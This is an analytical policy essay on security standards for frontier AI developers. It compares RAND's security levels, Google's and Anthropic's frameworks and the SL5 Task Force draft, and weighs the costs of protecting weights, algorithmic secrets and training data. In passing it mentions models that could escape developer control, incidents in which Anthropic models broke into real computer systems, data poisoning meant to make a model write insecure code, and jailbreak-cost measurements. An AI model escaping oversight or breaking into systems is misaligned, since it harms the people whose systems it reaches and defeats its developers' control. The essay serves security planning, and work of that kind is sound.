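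Neither Google nor Anthropic could have cited RAND's second report in these versions, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published it 12 days after Anthropic's took effect and three months after Google's. Anthropic's policies page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. Google's version 3.1 was still its newest in September.

Less than five months without a change is too short to show lock-in. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, dates Google's earlier versions to May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025, so versions have come seven to nine months apart. Google also promises a review at least once a year, which makes the next one due by April 2027. If the next version still has no goal for protecting secrets, the lock-in argument will look stronger. Even then, Google might have considered the insight levels and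 decided they cost too much.

Both companies also use the levels to prevent unauthorised changes to a model, which RAND left out of its scale. Some of RAND's measures help against both theft and tampering, such as restricting access to the weights and regularly comparing systems with a trusted copy of their configuration. But a cap on outgoing data doesn't stop an intruder from altering the weights in place.

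Google acknowledges such a mismatch in a footnote. It applies the levels to models that could automate AI research or escape their developer's control, though RAND didn't design the scale for this. Google uses the scale for now because it is "the most useful reference in this area". This suggests the scale owes some of its influence to a lack of alternatives. Google might switch fairly readily if somebody produced a better one.

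### Does effort follow the list?

The best evidence that a security scale for weights can steer attention toward weights is Google's reasoning about models that accelerate AI research. Google recommends SL3 for these models rather than a higher, more disruptive level. This is partly because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with a company's workflows, so someone who stole only the weights would gain less.

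That is a reasonable argument for spending less on protecting weights, but also for spending more on protecting the workflows. These probably include some of what RAND now calls algorithmic insights. Google's framework recommends no level of protection for them, and RAND had no scale of such levels until July 2026.

Anthropic's record, by contrast, suggests that a company can plan to protect its secrets without a security scale that calls for it. In October 2024, 21 months before RAND published its insight levels, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its next security standard. They included clearance levels and compartments to control which employees could see "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings that govern a training run), and monitoring of access to other valuable intellectual property.

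Security practice can also change while a framework stays the same. After the July incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic described a month of changes to its security and alignment work but did not issue a new version of its policy. It keeps many of its goals in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it can revise more freely because the goals are public targets, not firm commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had started its "moonshot" research projects, which the policy describes as a search for unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It then replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals.

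Another goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around the model's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of outside researchers who look for such weaknesses for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. The goal concerned misuse by customers, so it is only indirect evidence about protection against theft. But it shows that a company can set, meet and retire a target in well under a year, much faster than RAND has revised its scale.

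### What a shared scale is good for

RAND's levels give outsiders a common scale for comparing companies that would otherwise describe their security in incompatible terms. Google and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but they seem to differ about what should happen before that. Google recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, while Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 when AI appears to be doubling the pace of progress.

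The comparison covers only what the companies recommend, though, and it works less well when a company invents its own level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, earlier versions of the framework recommended SL2 for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. In April 2026 Google raised this to its own level, SL2+, without having to wait for RAND. SL2+ may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

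But SL2+ has no matching attacker tier. It is aimed at the main groups in OC3, yet Google doesn't claim it would probably stop an OC3 operation, which SL3 should do. Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose an OC3-level theft threat. That may be right, but an outsider can't tell which attackers SL2+ should keep out.

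Another reply to the lock-in argument is that companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, and Google four since May 2024. However, the number of versions is a poor measure of how well a company adapts to new attacks. None of the four versions Anthropic issued between April and July 2026 changed its recommended security levels. They mostly dealt with capability thresholds, risk reports and outside review.

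Revisions can also weaken security. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They point out that when a company keeps no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. Anthropic keeps a log, so anyone can read and dispute its reasons.

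### How Anthropic's first policy aged

Anthropic's policy shows how quickly detailed rules can go out of date. The first version, from September 2023, specified how and when the company should test its models and defined AI Safety Levels with lists of required controls. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules.

Anthropic's policy had named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic later found and used tests that it thought gave better evidence, though on one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first. The policy also required a safety margin large enough for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic's methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. A rule requiring tests every three months had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

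In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced several specific methods with general requirements. It explained in the policy's changelog that specific methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". It also rewrote its ASL-3 safeguards to describe the result it wanted instead of particular measures. In the current version, Anthropic still uses the old levels to describe its existing protections but no longer lists controls for future ones, an approach it found "overly rigid".

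This supports the critics' view that detailed requirements age quickly. It is much weaker evidence that companies can't update them, since Anthropic replaced its rules after little more than a year. But Anthropic had an easier task than RAND's users would have, because it owned the text, so its executives could propose a change and its board could approve it. If RAND revised its benchmarks, every company that relied on them would have to go through its own similar process.

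In the October 2024 rewrite, Anthropic also dropped its promise to protect models at its ASL-2 standard against distillation, because those models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. Sixteen months later, it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. The promise might not have prevented this, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to resist distillation anyway, but outsiders lost a specific commitment they could have used to judge its efforts.

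### What flexibility costs

Google adopted RAND's goals but not its benchmarks. It expects its measures to "evolve substantially" and can change them without amending its framework, which answers much of the lock-in argument. But this leaves outsiders with a vague promise, because a Google security level means controls "generally aligned with" the RAND level of the same number, and Google also accepts a different level of security if it judges that to be adequate.

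Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that a developer has contained the risk from its models, a standard that can also take account of new attacks and defences. But Anthropic admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. RAND created its levels partly to solve this problem, so a company that moves away from fixed lists has to find another solution.

Anthropic relies mainly on outside review to address this problem. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research, and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must have an independent reviewer assess a version with few or no redactions. The reviewer publishes an opinion on whether the company's reasoning is sound. A good reviewer could notice a new attack that no list mentions. However, Anthropic largely decides for itself whether a report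 meets these conditions. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

Google offers less assurance, with neither a list of measures nor an outside reviewer, so the public has to rely on Google's own judgement of its security. In a post on version 3.1, the GovAI researcher welcomes SL2+ but criticises Google for not specifying when it would involve outside experts or what information they would receive.

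The problem extends beyond these two companies. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, the median score was 18 percent. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so many companies could already be much more specific. The scores cover risk management in general, not only security, and they measure what companies write down, which can differ from what they do.

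Legal penalties could make the wording even vaguer. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so companies have a reason to avoid precise promises. According to the same GovAI post, Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet their legal obligations, but Google doesn't appear to have. A security level in Google's framework may therefore carry more legal weight than one in Anthropic's policy, which would give Google more reason to keep its definition vague.

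A company could commit to a RAND goal, start from the benchmark for that level, and publish a dated record of which measures it had replaced and why. If some details would help attackers, it could show those to an auditor in confidence. The company would keep most of its flexibility, because it could change a defence as soon as it needed to, and outsiders could still see whether its security had become stronger or weaker.

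## What would a broader standard cover, and what would it cost?

The most detailed plan for a broader standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to keep out the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) start from RAND's OC5 attacker in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but ask companies to protect much more than weights. They published version 0.1 in March, and the Task Force's online edition (2026), updated on 4 June, has the same version number and contains 43 controls.

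The Task Force's draft covers a company's most capable models, along with any research and software that could help a rival build similar ones. It also covers the models' inputs, which an attacker could poison, and their outputs, which a rival could use for distillation. The company should stop attackers from stealing, altering or disabling any of these. RAND's two scales deal only with theft and leaks. A company that claims "SL5" could therefore mean RAND's level for weights, RAND's level for insights or the Task Force's broader version. The Task Force leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

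Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their design depends on this, because a model on the SL5 network can't serve the public. A company that still relied on selling access would have to offer customers a different, less protected model.

About 100 specialists worked on the technical side, including security engineers from leading AI developers. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, but that doesn't imply endorsement.

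### A network within a network

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites through encrypted lines, so staff in a San Francisco office could use a data centre elsewhere. Each line needs two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

Within this network, the company keeps its weights in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. All work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training and running the model, happens there. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments that the model designs run outside the enclave, in a confined environment on the wider SL5 network.

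As at RAND's SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft leaves the limit, which depends on the model's size, as one of its open questions.

A strict limit could hamper the automated research that the draft is supposed to protect. If a company set the limit so that copying a 2-terabyte model would take ten years, about 550 megabytes of text, or 130 million tokens, could leave each day. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so the limit would allow only about 30 agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. If only a tenth of the text had to leave, the company could run about 300 agents, which may still be far fewer than it wants.

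The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several data centres, because each enclave must stay in a single building. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues admit this might rule out such training. They are also unsure whether any long-distance line can be secured against a state.

The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have shielded walls, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. A company protecting only its weights and encryption keys can adopt fewer of these rules than one also guarding against sabotage and the theft of algorithmic secrets. Widening the standard therefore adds construction costs as well as paperwork.

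The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances. The company rescreens ordinary employees every 18 months and custodians every 13. Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting could be enough against a state.

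Chips are another obstacle, because the draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or opens the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so the Task Force published its requirements for chips, buildings and staff first. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

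### Filling in the blanks in a government catalogue

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for an organisation to complete. An overlay keeps NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what SL5 would add.

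NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, for example, requires an organisation to prevent information from being taken out and to run tests as often as it chooses. The Task Force adds the hardware limit on outgoing data, but lets the company choose the limit and how often to test it. Two companies could therefore both comply even if a thief would need one year to copy the weights from the first and fifty years from the second.

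The overlay also covers only part of SL5. It deals with measures that take years to prepare, and the Task Force plans to add most of the others from existing government standards. NIST has been developing its own overlays for AI systems since 2025, so companies may eventually have to reconcile those with the Task Force's.

The draft is more specific than RAND's benchmarks in some places, such as the rating of encryption devices. But it lets a company's own chief security officer certify the company's buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question, and it is a serious weakness in a standard meant to reassure outsiders.

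### Protection against sabotage

Unlike a thief, a saboteur only has to get something into a company, so a limit on outgoing data doesn't protect against attacks such as poisoned training data. A state that can't copy a rival's model might still want to ruin it or make it write subtly insecure code.

Under the draft, all outside data first go to a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems. Software screens the data for hidden attacks, and people review at least a sample of what it flags. The company also records which version of the software checked which data, so that it can recheck the data when detection improves. Signed code and protected chips make it harder to tamper with the system that runs the model.

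This process is sensible, but it relies on detection, which is still an unsolved problem. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and that nobody knows whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. A company could therefore follow every step and still train on poisoned data.

States carry out sabotage of this kind. Brundage gives the example of the Natanz uranium enrichment plant, which Israel and the United States sabotaged even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect it. The Stuxnet computer attack on the plant reportedly cost around $1 billion, the budget RAND gives its OC5 attacker.

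The draft offers less guidance on availability. It recommends using several suppliers where possible, so that losing one doesn't halt the work. Secrecy can also conflict with availability. An encryption device that shuts down its line whenever it fails prevents data from leaking, but it cuts off contact between the sites on either side. How to provide backups for such devices is another open question.

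### Where companies stand

All the public figures for companies' current security are estimates, and none comes from a published audit.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dean, in a forecast | Leading American companies at WSL2, Google possibly at WSL3 |
| 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Leading developers at roughly SL3 |
| December 2026 | Unnamed people cited by the Financial Times | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |

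Faisal reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agrees with the December estimate. She told the Financial Times that neither company was "even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story. Anthropic disputes the assessments, but in August it said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-day attacks. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so that exclusion is consistent with a rating just below SL3.

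SL5 is much further away. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. Companies have begun to prepare for state attackers, for example by recruiting from US intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

These estimates support a practical objection to widening the standard. If companies haven't finished protecting their weights at SL3, a broader standard might spread their security teams too thinly. A team building shielded rooms for researchers has less time to track down stray copies of the weights.

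However, attackers don't have to go after the asset a company protects first. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. Harjas cites a Tom's Hardware headline saying that the hackers also reached OpenAI's internal code and proposed a harmless change to prove it. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) apparently describes the same break-in and reports that it was part of a bug-hunting programme. Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. The incident supports that conclusion for code but shows little about weights, which neither account mentions.

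The objection is strongest against expensive additions such as new buildings. Limiting who can read the company's code and research costs much less, and many of the measures for doing so also make the weights safer. A company can start on these measures while still working towards SL3.

### What stricter security costs

Brundage uses the term "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He thinks they are right about the drawbacks. The main one is slower research, rather than spending on equipment. Restricting access to a model limits how many people can work on it, and employees complain even about fairly standard measures such as company phones. Requiring everyone to hold a security clearance would exclude the many non-citizens American AI companies depend on. In the worst case,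 security measures could destroy the lead they were meant to protect.

Brundage argues that a company could not realistically adopt a measure that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a competitor. He wrote this soon after the release of GPT-4.5, when he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival.

As a rough example, suppose a company has a three-month lead and stricter security slows its research by 10 percent. It then loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the stricter security is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by at least 40 percentage points. If it slowed research by half, the company would lose six months of progress a year, twice what it would lose to a theft.

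This calculation counts only the company's own losses. If a stolen model helped someone carry out an attack, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a company that considers only its own interests will spend too little on security. That is a good argument for governments to require some measures or help pay for them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should have to. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) mainly argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility and not as a private business decision. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

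Brundage also favours sharing the costs, for instance through public funding for confidential computing and free, well-documented designs for secure interfaces. Like RAND, he thinks weights are unusually well suited to protection, so he rejects the doomers' conclusion. He compares weights to nuclear weapons, which countries have kept both safe and ready for use, and to the private keys used by secure websites. The second comparison is closer, since those keys support services that billions of people use. But a key can stay in a few devices that do one simple job, whereas a popular model has to run on thousands of machines.

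He is not optimistic about protecting algorithmic secrets. He suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much because they are so easy to pass on. He would still protect some for a while, but thinks any big joint effort across the industry should go into weights. This is the best argument for keeping the standard narrow, and it still allows modest protection of other assets.

### Can anyone contain weights?

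Alec Muffett, who has worked with large computer systems since 1985, thinks even the narrow goal of securing model weights is misguided. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal terms, but people copied it anyway. Linux, a free alternative, later displaced most versions of Unix. Muffett concludes that companies win by sharing their work widely and innovating faster than everyone else.

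He expects the same to happen with AI. He writes that less than two years after the first leak of a major company's model, people were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 computers.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because AT&T had to hand over its code, whereas a company that sells answers from its own servers doesn't have to give anyone the weights. DeepSeek chose to release its 671-billion-parameter models, which shows that rivals catch up and publish, but not that a company can't protect its weights. Muffett's advice is about commercial success and doesn't address what happens if a model can help people build weapons.

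He is right that containment is temporary. AISI found that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, which suggests that guarding weights often delays the spread of new hacking abilities by about half a year. That could be enough time for software makers to fix the flaws a new model can find, but the delay is worth much less if nobody uses it.

### Secrecy and safety research

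Dividing research into compartments also means fewer "eyeballs" on each problem, as Brundage puts it. He is concerned about research in general, but this also applies to safety research, where a mistake may be harder to notice from the results alone.

Some safety researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. They need direct access to the weights, so under the SL5 draft they would have to work in an enclave. Every new piece of analysis code would need testing and a signature, and they could no longer explore the model by trying one short command after another. Outside researchers would need the highest staff clearance or a constant escort. The draft doesn't settle how a company should vet people from other countries.

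Stricter security could also be harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic objects that RAND rated it without seeing its internal systems, but a company at SL5 would have even more reason to keep assessors out. The company could admit a few vetted reviewers, but the public would then have to trust their findings without seeing the evidence.

Few models need SL5, which limits these costs. Outsiders can also test how a model behaves without handling its weights, if the company gives them supervised access. A good standard would include that access from the start, because adding it after a company has built its enclaves may be expensive.

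### Three designs applied to one company

A broader standard could give a company one overall level or a separate level for each asset, or it could report measured outcomes such as how long a theft would take.

A hypothetical company called Alder has a 2-terabyte model and limits outgoing data so strictly that a full copy would take ten years to steal. But 600 employees can read every training recipe, and the company adds internet text to its training data with little screening. Assessors who apply RAND's attacker tiers to all three assets judge that the weights would withstand OC4 operations, the recipes OC2 and the training data only OC1.

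| | One overall level | A level for each asset | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every asset, if the weakest one sets the level | Only assets for which somebody has written levels | Only what testers can measure |
| Checkability | Simple to read, but hides which asset is weak | Shows the weak assets, but relies on expert judgement | Outsiders can repeat the tests, at least for weaker attackers |
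| Cost | High, because every asset needs the same protection | Lower, because the company can set priorities | Moderate for weaker attackers, enormous for states |
| Alder's result | Level 1 | Weights 4, recipes 2, training data 1 | A year to steal a compressed model, 12 of 20 decoy recipes taken, 70 of 100 planted documents missed |

With one overall level, Alder would get the same grade as a company that has done almost nothing. If the grade depended on weights alone, Alder would be at level 4, and the grade wouldn't show how well it protects its recipes. The Task Force's draft is closest to the single overall level, since one SL5 covers all the critical assets. That makes sense for a company that is about to automate its research and can't risk a weak point. Most other companies would pay for strong protection where they don't need it.

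Separate levels describe Alder much better. They also let Alder decide that its recipes matter more than its training data, or the reverse. RAND has taken this approach with its scales for weights and insights, but it has no levels for integrity or availability, so someone would have to write them. Each new scale would also require another assessment and produce another result that companies could omit from their announcements.

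The last column of the table comes from tests that Alder could commission. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief can shrink the weights to a tenth of their size, so a theft that would otherwise take ten years might take only one. Suppose testers send out dummy data and Alder takes 30 days to notice. By then, a real thief would have about 8 percent of the compressed model. Suppose the testers also use one employee's login to look for 20 decoy recipes and find 12 in a week. Using decoys avoids the main difficulty with Dean's limit on leaks, because nobody has to decide which real secrets are most useful. In a third test, they plant 100 marked documents in outside data, and Alder's screening misses 70.

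FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, already measures and publishes an outcome for misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from a model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while attempts to get such help from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Buyers and regulators can understand these results without knowing which safeguards each company uses.

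Theft by a state is much harder to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that it stops at least 95 percent of operations in a given tier, Alder would have to defeat 59 independent tests in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If each test used the tier's full budget, this would cost $590,000 for OC2, $59 million for OC3, $590 million for OC4 and $59 billion for OC5. Testers can save money by starting inside the network and attacking one layer at a time, and AI should make the digital tests cheaper. But testers can't reproduce a spy whom a state has spent ten years placing in the company.

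The most practical design is therefore a separate level for each asset, with published test results alongside the lower levels and expert judgement for the higher ones. With this design, Alder would see that it could improve cheaply by restricting each recipe to the people who need it. This requires no new building, and Alder could repeat the decoy test a month later to see whether it had worked.
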